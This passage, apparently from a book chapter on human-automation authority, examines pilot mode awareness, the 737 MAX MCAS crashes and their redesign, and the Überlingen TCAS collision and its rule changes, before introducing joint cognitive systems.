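The early studies by Sarter and Woods cannot show how much of the trouble came from training and how much from design, because all their pilots used the same type of aircraft. A 1999 experiment by Aaron Sklar and Sarter helps separate the two. Pilots who felt a vibration on the wrist when a mode changed unexpectedly detected more of the changes, and detected them faster, than pilots who had only the usual visual display. The vibration gave them no extra knowledge of the automation, so the way a mode change is signaled must affect whether pilots notice it.

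Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator study published in 2007. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and height much more than the mode display, and they often missed automatic mode changes. Some looked at the display without working out what the new mode would do. These findings support the complaint that pilots monitor badly, but also suggest that poor monitoring is common among experienced crews and that designers should expect it.

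In both accidents, as on the 747 that fell towards the Pacific in 1985, the captain already had full formal authority. The crews needed to know what the automation was doing and to be able to take back everything it controlled with one obvious action. The modification that China Airlines had postponed would have come close to providing that action, because the first officer was already pushing the wheel.

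### Better warnings and newer rules

Sarter and Woods recommended using fewer modes where possible and signalling mode changes by sound or touch, since pilots' eyes are often busy. They also wanted pilots to keep practising unusual situations after their initial training. They were wary of a form of Billings's management by consent in which every member of the team, human and machine, must approve each input, because it would add to the workload that automation was supposed to reduce.

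After the Nagoya crash, the NTSB (1994), which investigates American transport accidents, asked for autopilots on the A300 and A310 to disconnect whenever a pilot applied a specified force to the controls, whatever the mode or height, and for an alert whenever the stabiliser moved. The FAA ordered airlines to install the Airbus modification on the A310 and A300-600 within 60 days. But the modification worked only above 400 feet, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission warned that a pilot who resisted the autopilot below that height could still put the aircraft into the same condition as at Nagoya.

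Since 2006, American certification rules have required new designs to display the current autopilot mode and any automatic changes, and have forbidden autopilots that create a hazard when a pilot overrides them by force. A rule that took effect in 2013 also requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously and to let the crew intervene.

Displaying the mode is not enough, since the Turkish Airlines crew had "RETARD" in front of them. In 2022 the FAA also advised airlines to train pilots in managing automated systems, monitoring the flight path and flying by hand. Airlines can apply this advice to aircraft already in service, whereas the certification rules mainly affect new designs. Until older aircraft leave service, their crews will have to make up for some weaknesses in the automation.

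## The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, which airlines began flying in 2017, had to compensate for a weakness in its automation that nobody had told them about. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor activated software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

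### What MCAS was for

The MAX was the newest version of the 737, an airliner that American regulators first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward on the wings. When the aircraft flew slowly with its nose high, the engines tended to push the nose up further. According to Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, Boeing corrected this with software because redesigning the aircraft would have meant a longer and more expensive certification. If regulators accepted the MAX as another 737, Boeing would have to test only what it had changed, and pilots of older 737s would need less training.

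According to Barshi, Degani and colleagues in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Boeing designed MCAS so that the MAX would pitch, and its control column would feel, like the previous generation of 737. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the large surface at the tail that the autopilot had moved at Nagoya. Pilots use a thumb switch to adjust the stabiliser, which is called "trimming" the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. A wheel in the cockpit turns whenever the stabiliser moves, and pilots can also turn the wheel by hand.

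According to *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), MCAS acted only when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) was high, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one. MCAS lowered the nose for up to about ten seconds at a time. A pilot could interrupt it with the thumb switch, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS started again about five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

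Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS from trimming the nose down. If the autopilot wrongly trims the nose down, pulling back triggers a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the trim motor. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, so its designers disabled that switch whenever MCAS was active. Barshi and colleagues point out that pulling back therefore stopped one kind of unwanted trim but not another. The designers could predict what pulling would do, but a pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabiliser could not.

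In a 2024 analysis of the crashes, Sidney Dekker and David Woods call automation like MCAS "literal-minded", an idea they take from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Such automation responds correctly to the situation indicated by its data but cannot tell when the aircraft's actual situation is different. Van Paassen and colleagues suggest that a person watching the same sensor on the two flights would have concluded it was broken, because it indicated a stall from the beginning while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally.

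### More power, same hazard rating

In late 2012, Boeing used a simulator to test what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. At the time, the software could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated the hazard "major", meaning that it would significantly reduce the safety margin or significantly increase the crew's work. For a "catastrophic" failure, which prevents a safe landing, a manufacturer has to show that the probability is no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

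In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit at low speed about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees, to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. It reassessed the hazard using both the simulator and engineering analysis, and kept the rating. There was some logic to this, since the stabiliser has less effect at low speed and Boeing judged a full activation there to be only "minor". The limit had barely changed at high speed, which Boeing considered the critical case.

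The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, pull back on the column and trim away the extra force at once. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would carry out the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which involves switching off the electric trim. Curran and colleagues report that the safety requirements were based on the assumption that an undistracted pilot could respond within three seconds.

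In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause the movement. Its test pilots therefore did not have to cope with the shaking control column and the warnings of conflicting speeds and altitudes that a real sensor fault would also produce.

The rating also made a single sensor look acceptable. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and that 99 crews in 100 cope with the effects. One aircraft would crash about every 10 million hours, a hundred times as often as the standard for catastrophic failures allows. If 999 crews in 1,000 coped, the rate would still be ten times too high. Checking the readings against the second sensor could have caught most such faults before any pilot had to respond.

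According to Dekker and Woods, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing's test pilots dismissed the concern. The FAA relies heavily on such employees. A 2011 government audit found that at one manufacturer they had made about 90% of the decisions on whether a new design complied with the rules. Curran and colleagues write that Boeing did not notify the FAA when it raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation to 2.5 degrees.

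Boeing also left MCAS out of the flight manual and the pilots' training. A certification rule partly excuses this, since it excludes information "not under the control of the crew" from the operating procedures, but it also requires procedures for foreseeable emergencies. In April 2017 Indonesian officials discussed MCAS at Boeing's factory while checking the aircraft's certification. Lion Air's pilots, who were responsible for the safety of each flight, did not hear of it for another year and a half.

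Boeing wanted to keep training costs down for its customers. Pilots took a computer-based course on how the MAX differed from older 737s, but it did not cover MCAS. Boeing also did not design simulator training for an unwanted activation. Ethiopian investigators listed both omissions as contributing factors in the second crash, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Dekker and Woods say that Boeing actively tried to keep MCAS from needing extra safety tests. The "major" rating fitted that aim, because a system that any crew could easily handle would seem to need no special training.

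### Lion Air 610

The captain's speed and altitude displays on the Lion Air aircraft had been failing intermittently for days. On 28 October engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with one that was off by 21 degrees, and their installation check did not reveal the error. On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the captain's column shook throughout and MCAS activated repeatedly. The crew stopped it by switching off the electric trim and landed safely. They recorded several faults in the aircraft's log, but not the shaking column or that they had switched off the electric trim.

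Indonesian rules make the captain responsible for deciding whether an aircraft is fit to fly. The captain who flew the next morning was therefore responsible for an aircraft whose log omitted the two most useful facts about it. The cockpit recording includes no discussion of the previous flight's faults, so he may not have made full use of what the log did contain.

The flight recorder shows how the two pilots and MCAS moved the stabiliser. The settings below use the cockpit trim scale, on which a lower number means more nose-down trim.

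| Local time | What happened to the stabiliser | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:20:35 | Nothing unusual. | The aircraft begins to lift off and the captain's column starts to shake, warning of a stall. Speed and altitude warnings follow. |
| 06:22:33 | The flaps finish retracting and MCAS activates for about 10 seconds, taking the setting from 6.1 to 3.8. | The captain has the flaps extended again and trims the nose up. |
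| 06:25:27 | The flaps are in again and MCAS restarts. | For over five minutes, the captain undoes each activation with the thumb switch. The first officer looks for and reads a checklist for unreliable airspeed. |
| 06:28:18 | MCAS continues. | The captain sends for an engineer who is travelling as a passenger. |
| 06:30:48 | The setting is about 5.4. | The captain asks the first officer to take over and talks to air traffic control. |
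| 06:31:00 to 06:31:48 | MCAS trims the nose down for 23 seconds in total. The setting falls to 0.3. | The first officer trims the nose up for 10 seconds in total and pulls hard on the column. |
| 06:31:54 | The recording ends. | |

The captain had more effective authority than he knew, because MCAS could not act while the flaps were extended. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed extended. Nobody in the cockpit knew that the flaps mattered, so retracting them again looked like an ordinary step after take-off.

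The captain's thumb switch also worked. Dekker and Woods write that MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than pilots could counter with this switch, but the flight recorder data show only that the switch was slower. MCAS lowered the setting by about a quarter of a unit a second and the switch raised it by about a fifth, so a pilot needed roughly 12 seconds to undo 10 seconds of MCAS. The captain usually trimmed long enough to do this. Barshi and colleagues count 21 activations before he handed over control.

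He told the first officer nothing about this. Investigators could not establish whether he was too busy, thought it was obvious or had not fully noticed how much he was trimming. Lion Air's manual did not require him to describe the aircraft's handling when he handed over control. The first officer made only short corrections with the thumb switch and tried to hold the nose up with the column. His pull reached 103 pounds. The limit in certification tests for a brief two-handed pull is 75 pounds.

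Some evidence also counts against the crew. The first officer was slow to find the checklist, and his training records mention earlier trouble with checklists and aircraft handling. Neither pilot declared an emergency, and air traffic control gave them eight heading changes while they struggled. But the false stall warning had begun as the aircraft left the ground, when it had no runway left to stop on and no height to lose. Barshi and colleagues argue that fear at such a moment reduces working memory and narrows attention. Boeing's tests had not put pilots under that strain.

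### Ethiopian 302

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA decided that pilots needed to know about MCAS. Regulators ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for dealing with it but did not require formal training, as Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports. According to AeroInside, Ethiopia's final report lists Boeing's failure to address Ethiopian Airlines' safety questions about MCAS as another contributing factor.

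Four months later, the crew of Flight 302 also got a false angle-of-attack reading just after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the first officer suggested switching off the electric trim. They did so at 08:40:37 local time, according to AeroInside's reading of the cockpit transcript. They had recognised the problem and taken the main step in the recommended procedure.

This stopped MCAS, but it also disabled their thumb switches. *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, an encyclopedia article, notes that each of the two cut-out switches on the MAX disabled all electrical control of the stabiliser, which was not true of both switches on earlier 737s. The crew had only the trim wheel left, which they were supposed to use under Boeing's procedure. But they were flying very fast with the nose still trimmed down, and the air pressed so hard on the tail that they could not turn the wheel.

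Even if the wheel had turned freely, moving the stabiliser by hand would have been slow. Each degree of movement takes 18 turns, according to an earlier version of the simulation study (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2023). Undoing one full MCAS activation of 2.5 degrees would therefore take 45 turns, or 45 seconds at one turn a second.

The crew switched the electric trim back on. MCAS was still receiving the false reading and pushed the nose down again, and the crew did not recover from the dive.

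The Ethiopian pilots were in a full double bind, much more clearly than the Lion Air crew. They knew what the aircraft was doing and what they needed to do about it, but a reviewer could fault them for either of their options. If they left the trim power off, they would be following the procedure but unable to move the trim wheel. If they restored it, they would regain their thumb switches but also reactivate MCAS.

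### Knowing, seeing and having the strength

The pilots on these flights lacked effective authority over MCAS because they did not know it existed, could not see that it was acting, or could not overcome its effect on the aircraft.

| | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the crew know that MCAS existed? | No | No | Yes, from written instructions |
| Could they see it acting? | Only the moving trim wheel and falling nose | The same | The same |
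| Could they overcome it? | Yes, by switching off the electric trim | The captain could with his thumb switch. The first officer could not with the column. | Not with the trim wheel at that speed |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

Knowing about MCAS was neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping control of the aircraft. The crew on 28 October had never heard of it but kept control by treating the symptoms as a runaway stabiliser. They had also talked to an engineer about the aircraft's faults before the flight, which may have helped. The Ethiopian pilots had been warned about MCAS but still struggled to turn the trim wheel.

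The second problem was partly due to a software error. Boeing had certified the MAX with an alert, "AOA DISAGREE", to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but the error meant it worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. Dekker and Woods say the alert was missing on 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error soon after the aircraft entered service, decided it was not a safety issue and scheduled the correction for the next software update.

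Indonesian investigators thought the message would have helped, even though it would not have named or stopped MCAS, because the crew on 28 October would probably have logged it. The engineers in Jakarta would then have run a check that could have exposed the faulty sensor before Flight 610 left.

The pilots' lack of strength against MCAS matters most for the principle that whoever answers for an outcome must hold matching authority. Dekker and Woods describe MCAS as acting about twice as strongly as the pilot's column. This fits Woods and Sarter's older description of automation as strong, silent and difficult to direct. Better manuals and displays would have addressed only the silence. Both captains were in command under the usual rule, but the aircraft's designers had given a motor more control over pitch than a pilot could exert by pulling on the column.

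### Could the crews have saved the aircraft?

Ethiopia's final report blamed Boeing alone and said that MCAS had put Flight 302 into an "unrecoverable" dive, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). American and French investigators sharply criticised the report, though they did not dispute Boeing's part in the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had sent comments on a draft, but Ethiopia left them out of the final report. The NTSB (2022) then took the unusual step of publishing them on its own website.

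The NTSB had a good case when it argued that following the existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". The crew on 28 October did recover, with less information than the Ethiopian crew had. The Lion Air captain showed that the thumb switch could undo each MCAS activation, so a crew that trimmed the nose back up before cutting power to the trim motor would have had little need to turn the trim wheel by hand. Less engine thrust would also have kept the speed down and made the wheel easier to turn.

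Dekker and Woods reply that investigators who find such an escape route have time and information that the crew lacked, and tend to underplay the uncertainty and workload in the cockpit. They add that the procedure failed because it told pilots to use the wheel, but at the speed the plane had reached in the MCAS dive, they could not overcome the forces on the tail. They also object to calling the accidents simple design errors that a second sensor would have fixed. In their view, Boeing had done almost nothing to enable pilots to supervise MCAS, and other industries are making the same mistake as they deploy powerful automation.

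They also reject the defence that the software ran as its designers intended, so the automation did not fail. This defence counts only the software as the automation, but a pilot deals with the software, the sensor, the warnings and the means of intervening together.

The NTSB's argument shows that a good response could have saved the aircraft, and investigators have to examine what the crew did if the next crew is to learn to trim before cutting the power. But the argument does not justify the "major" rating, which was safe only if nearly every crew would respond correctly, including crews with a false stall warning just above the ground. Two of the three crews described here did not. Three crews are far too few to calculate a failure rate, but the result is hard to reconcile with Boeing's expectation that pilots would handle the hazard easily.

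It is also harder to blame the Ethiopian crew for departing from the procedure than for their speed. They turned the power back on after the approved method had stopped working. If they had kept it off and crashed, a reviewer could have asked why they kept trying to turn a wheel that would not move.

### What the redesign gave back

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash. Boeing's redesigned MCAS, which Curran and colleagues describe, differs in four main ways:

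- It compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column.
- A monitor in the flight control computer stops trim commands that MCAS generates in error.

The limit on stabiliser movement returns the most authority to pilots. A crew that doesn't know why the nose is dropping can now stop it by instinctively pulling back on the control column. Comparing the sensors makes this emergency much rarer, but doesn't help pilots regain control if MCAS still activates wrongly. The FAA also required simulator training before pilots could fly the MAX again, so Boeing did not spare its customers that cost.

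Van Paassen and colleagues judge automation by whether people keep "meaningful control", a real possibility of controlling the outcome and achieving their goals. Billings explained full authority in a similar way, as the means to intervene constructively. The original MCAS did not leave the Ethiopian crew with meaningful control. The new version should give pilots that control, though not over every movement, since MCAS can still trim the nose down without their input.

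### Should one side always win?

Curran and colleagues think the redesign overcorrected. They describe the original MCAS as giving the machine fixed priority over the pilot, and the new one as giving the pilot fixed priority instead. They argue that either can be wrong, so a design that always favours one will fail whenever that one makes a serious mistake.

They tested this by rebuilding both versions from public information in an open-source flight simulator. To check the model, they simulated 225 take-offs and 100 landings and reproduced the path of Lion Air 610 with a constant sensor error of 15 degrees. They then introduced sensor faults of different sizes and durations, usually with a simulated pilot who reacted after five seconds. In other runs, the pilot made the error, pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled.

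| Simulated problem | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | Their proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor reads high enough to trigger MCAS, and the pilot reacts after five seconds | Crash | Recovery | Recovery |
| Both sensors are wrong by a similar amount | MCAS cannot detect it | MCAS cannot detect it | Recovery |
| Pilot pulls the nose up to 50 degrees and stalls | Recovery if the pilot reacts within about 5.6 seconds | Recovery if the pilot reacts within about 3.9 seconds | About the same as the original |

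The redesign worked as Boeing intended when one sensor failed. In the stall, however, it gave the pilot about 31% less time to react, because the new MCAS pushes the nose down only once, while the old one did so repeatedly.

In their own version, whether the pilot or MCAS prevails depends on the sensor data. The software estimates the angle of attack from other instruments and compares the estimate with the readings from both sensors. If the sensors fail the comparison, the software discards their readings and MCAS does nothing, so the pilot prevails. If they pass, MCAS can activate repeatedly, as the original did, and prevails over the pilot.

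The argument about sensors is persuasive. Ice or another shared cause could affect both sensors alike, and a check based on different instruments might catch the error. The stall result is weaker evidence against giving pilots final authority. Airliners almost never fly with the nose 50 degrees up, and Barshi and colleagues describe MCAS as a way to reproduce the feel of an older aircraft, not as a rescue system.

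The model of the original MCAS also leaves out the switches that cut off its control of the stabiliser, which Curran and colleagues say pilots did not have. They find that no reaction, however quick, could save the aircraft if the false reading lasted long enough. The crew on 28 October had such a reading for a whole flight, but they used the switches and landed. The simulated crashes therefore show only what happens when a pilot cannot turn MCAS off.

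Changing priority from moment to moment could also bring back the problem that Barshi and colleagues found in the column switch. A pilot who cannot tell whether the software has accepted the sensors' readings cannot predict whether pulling on the column will override the software. Curran and colleagues accept part of this concern. They want pilots to learn what the proposed system does and where it can fail, be able to disable it, and try it in hundreds of hours of simulated flight before any aircraft carries it.

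## Collision avoidance, where responsibility moved with authority

Boeing's redesign of MCAS narrowed the gap between authority and responsibility by giving pilots back some control. Air traffic control offers an example of the other remedy, which is to relieve people of responsibility for the result when they lose authority to a machine.

Dekker recalls how Billings reacted to Free Flight, a plan to let airliners choose their own routes instead of following fixed airways. Its supporters accepted that controllers could not detect every conflict among so many irregular routes and would have to rely on automation. Billings objected that people would still hold the controller responsible in the end, and that this made no sense unless the controller had full authority. He had already seen automated systems limit controllers' authority without making it obvious to them.

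International rules relieve the controller of responsibility in one kind of emergency, contrary to what the objection assumes. If an aircraft's collision avoidance system orders the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot leaves the assigned path to comply, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft away from others affected by its manoeuvre.

### How TCAS gives its orders

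The usual system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). According to *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022), the idea of a device that would work independently of air traffic control emerged in 1955, and the FAA decided to develop TCAS in 1981. It has been mandatory in the United States since 1993 and in Europe since 2000.

TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude, and calculates whether any of them will come too close. Between 20 and 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, it warns the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the danger persists, it issues a "resolution advisory", such as "climb, climb". Pilots must now treat this advisory as an order. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots have five seconds to start the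 manoeuvre and should climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. TCAS can later call for a faster climb or descent, or reverse the order.

TCAS needs no equipment on the ground, so it can still prevent a collision after a controller has made a mistake. For the same reason, its orders appear only in the cockpit, and the controller usually learns of one only when a pilot reports it by radio or the aircraft's altitude changes on the radar screen.

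### Two crews, two sources of orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both cruising at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs what each party did.

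| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic. | TCAS warns of traffic. | |
| 43 | The captain tells the pilot flying to descend. | | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 36 | TCAS announces "climb, climb". A copilot points this out, and the captain answers that the controller "is guiding us down". | TCAS announces "descend, descend". The captain starts descending within about two seconds. | Knows of neither order. |
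| 29 | The descent continues. | The descent continues. | Repeats the instruction, then gives the wrong direction for the other aircraft. |
| 13 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent". | Is dealing with an Airbus on another frequency and does not hear them. |
| 8 | TCAS announces "increase climb". The copilot says, "It says climb!" | | His radar screen first shows the Boeing's descent. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. | | |

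All 71 people died.

The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had obeyed the same source of orders. The Boeing had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed beneath it with slightly more than the 1,000 feet of separation normally required there. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev's descent would have separated them by about as much. TCAS could not correct the mistake by reversing its orders, because a reversal required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and they were descending almost level with each other.

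The Tupolev's captain was in a double bind. Controllers' instructions are normally binding, but his flight manual prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS order. It also described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and called TCAS an additional instrument. He had already started to descend when the contradictory TCAS order came. None of the crew had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator.

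Even the guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the world's aviation rules, was confusing. One ICAO document warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS order, but the warning was in an attachment to a mainly technical text. Another said that nothing in the TCAS procedures should prevent pilots from using their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. In 1998 European regulators gave pilots clearer advice, to follow TCAS if it contradicted a controller, but their leaflet had no legal force for either aircraft.

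The BFU criticised the "full authority" passage for giving pilots a freedom they should not have had. At night a captain cannot judge by eye whether another aircraft is above or below, and has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". This is a serious problem for Billings's rule that the pilot must be in command. The Tupolev's captain had the formal authority the rule calls for, but he also needed to know which order the other crew would follow.

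The controller also had more authority on paper than in practice. His colleague had gone to rest, as managers had allowed for years on quiet nights, so he was working alone at two positions. Maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he did not realise it was missing. His telephone lines were down, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision could not reach him.

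BFU still counted the controller's late instruction among the immediate causes, because he would have had to give it at least a minute earlier to keep the aircraft properly separated. It also blamed his company's management for the staffing. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the company accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

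### Which rules changed

In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller told them. ICAO has since done so, but it had already relieved controllers of responsibility before the accident.

| | Rules in July 2002 | Rules now |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the pilot obeys if orders conflict | Unclear | TCAS, unless this would endanger the aircraft |
| When the controller's responsibility ends | When the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow TCAS | The same, or when a pilot reports a TCAS order |
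| When it resumes | When the controller acknowledges that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or gives a new clearance that the crew acknowledge | The same |

IATA, the airlines' trade association, states in its guidance that pilots who receive a resolution advisory (RA) "shall follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction. The rule for controllers is paragraph 15.7.3.3 of ICAO's manual *Air Traffic Management* (2016), last amended in November 2024. Under the wording reproduced in SKYbrary's *ATCO Actions in Case of Loss of Separation*, the controller "ceases to be responsible for providing separation" between the aircraft with the RA and any other aircraft affected "as a direct consequence of the manoeuvre". BFU quotes an almost identical rule, then numbered 15.6.3.3, that was in force in 2002. The main addition since then is that a pilot's report of an RA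 is enough to end the controller's responsibility. ICAO only recommends these procedures to governments, so they apply only where a government has put them into force.

Read literally, the 2002 rule relieved the Zurich controller of responsibility for separating the Boeing from aircraft affected by its manoeuvre when the Boeing began to follow TCAS, about half a minute before the collision. He did not know this, so the rule could not stop him from giving orders, and a few seconds later he repeated the instruction that kept the Tupolev descending. The rule also did not excuse his failure to separate the aircraft earlier, when he was fully responsible for both.

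### What "responsible" means in the rule

In 2015, lawyers for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and DFS, the German air traffic control company, concluded in *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* that "responsible" in the rule has a legal as well as an operational meaning. A controller owes a duty to pilots who rely on the controller's instructions. A pilot who is following TCAS is no longer relying on them, so the controller cannot be liable during that time.

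They found it less clear which other aircraft the rule covers. Suppose an aircraft obeys a TCAS order to climb and approaches a third aircraft that has not yet received its own order. The manoeuvre has affected the third aircraft, so the controller may no longer be responsible for keeping the two apart, although its crew still expect to rely on the controller. The lawyers suggested ending the controller's responsibility only for aircraft whose TCAS orders the controller has been told about.

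Their wording is clearer and would protect the third aircraft better. But it would have left the Zurich controller responsible throughout, because he never heard about the Boeing's order. He would have been answering for a manoeuvre he neither controlled nor knew about, which is what Billings objected to. Sending TCAS orders automatically to the controller's screen, as the BFU recommended in 2004, would largely solve this problem.

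No wording can fully settle what a court will decide. The lawyers observe that courts increasingly hold controllers liable for negligence even when the duty is not in their manual, and prosecutors in several countries have charged controllers with crimes.

### How often pilots comply

Relieving the controller of responsibility makes sense only if pilots follow TCAS. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, checked whether they do, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. In *What's going on up there?*, they report that by a strict measure pilots followed only 38% of orders. IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, called the trend "alarming" and noted that 34% of the aircraft manoeuvred in the opposite direction.

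The strict measure exaggerates the problem, because it checks the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the order. A pilot in level flight has five seconds to react and then needs 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute at the recommended acceleration, so even a pilot who responded correctly would narrowly fail. An aircraft that was climbing fast when TCAS told it to level off could count as going the wrong way because it was still slowing its climb.

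Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised a second measure that allows for reaction time and acceleration. By this measure, pilots followed 55% of orders, responded too weakly to 31% and did not respond to 9%. They responded more strongly than necessary to 4% and went the wrong way on 1%.

Pilots in the study followed 63% of orders to level off but only 31% of orders to climb or descend. In 38 cases, TCAS ordered a climb or descent while the aircraft was flying level, as it did for both aircraft at Überlingen. Only two of the crews in those cases had responded fully after eight seconds, and 24 had not responded at all. These numbers are small, and the study did not investigate the pilots' reasons, so slow reactions cannot be distinguished from distrust of TCAS.

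Weak compliance also exposes a gap in the current rule. Once a pilot reports a TCAS order, the controller is no longer responsible for separation and must stop directing the aircraft. If the pilot does not follow the order, nobody is separating the aircraft, except perhaps the other crew.

One response is to leave less to the pilot. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot, which flies the avoidance manoeuvre itself if it is on. If a pilot is flying by hand, the cockpit display shows how to follow the order. The news story *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that a manufacturer adopted automatic avoidance partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. The function should remove much of the delay found in the radar study. It also means that the pilot has to act to refuse the order rather than to follow it, which Billings called management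 by exception.

### When the order is wrong

Pilots still have to decide whether an order is one of the rare ones they should refuse. ICAO's rules of the air keep the captain responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. After an accident, a reviewer could blame a captain for obeying a dangerous order or for refusing a good one, much as reviewers could blame the users of expert systems. A captain who obeys now has a much better defence, because the rules require obedience.

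If pilots should obey TCAS because they have no better information, as BFU reasoned, they usually have no good way to tell when an order is false. OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, has reported false TCAS alerts in Washington and raised the possibility of cyber attacks. Pilots can also misunderstand a correct order. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus A319 pilot who was told to "adjust vertical speed" while climbing and climbed much faster, nearly causing a collision. Newer versions of TCAS use "level off" instead.

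Obeying is still the better general policy, because following a false order usually does less harm than ignoring a real one. An aircraft that climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute for twenty seconds moves about 500 feet from its assigned altitude, half the usual vertical separation. The maneuver could injure people who are not strapped in or create a new conflict, but it is much less likely than a collision to kill everyone aboard.

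The policy suits TCAS because the system chooses only a vertical manoeuvre, for less than a minute in a case like Überlingen, and the controller takes over again after a definite exchange of messages. TCAS also depends on other equipment, since it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that about 50 aircraft a day were flying in a mode that gives traffic warnings but no orders.

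Free Flight would have been much harder to handle this way. Its automation would have checked for conflicts throughout every flight, so controllers would have had no brief emergency in which to hand over responsibility and then take it back. Relieving them of responsibility for every conflict the automation missed would have removed most of what they answer for, and someone else would have had to take on that responsibility continuously.

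## Rescue robots and the principle restated for joint cognitive systems

Under Free Flight, crews, controllers and computers would each have controlled part of the traffic, in shares that changed from minute to minute. Much other work with automation divides control in a similar way. From about 2000, researchers in cognitive systems engineering paid less attention to how much authority a commander should have over a tool, and more to how a group of people and machines should share and transfer authority.

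### Two books on joint cognitive systems

In 1983, Hollnagel and Woods proposed that engineers treat people and machines as one system. They developed the idea in two books titled *Joint Cognitive Systems*, one on its foundations (2005) and one on patterns in actual work (2006). Sanderson explains in *Understanding Cognitive Work* (2017) that the 2005 book defines a joint cognitive system as a cognitive system, such as a person, combined with another cognitive system or with the objects and rules it uses in its work. By this definition, a mechanic with a written procedure is a joint cognitive system, and so is a pilot with an autopilot.

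Bade (2008), who reviewed both books in *Cognitive systems*, characterises such a system by "co-agency rather than interaction". Interaction suggests two parties exchanging messages, like the hypothetical expert system and its user, whereas co-agency means that they act on the process together. The pair has control if it can keep the process on course despite disturbances, which requires a good model of the process and enough different ways to respond.

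A machine can help an operator by extending their reach or by interpreting the process for them. A lever that pushes back when a robot's arm meets a slab extends the operator's sense of touch. A screen that displays only "path clear" interprets the rubble, and the operator may know nothing else about the slab. Hollnagel and Woods wanted machines that extend people's reach. Their preference matters for authority because an operator cannot usefully overrule an interpretation without some other view of the process.

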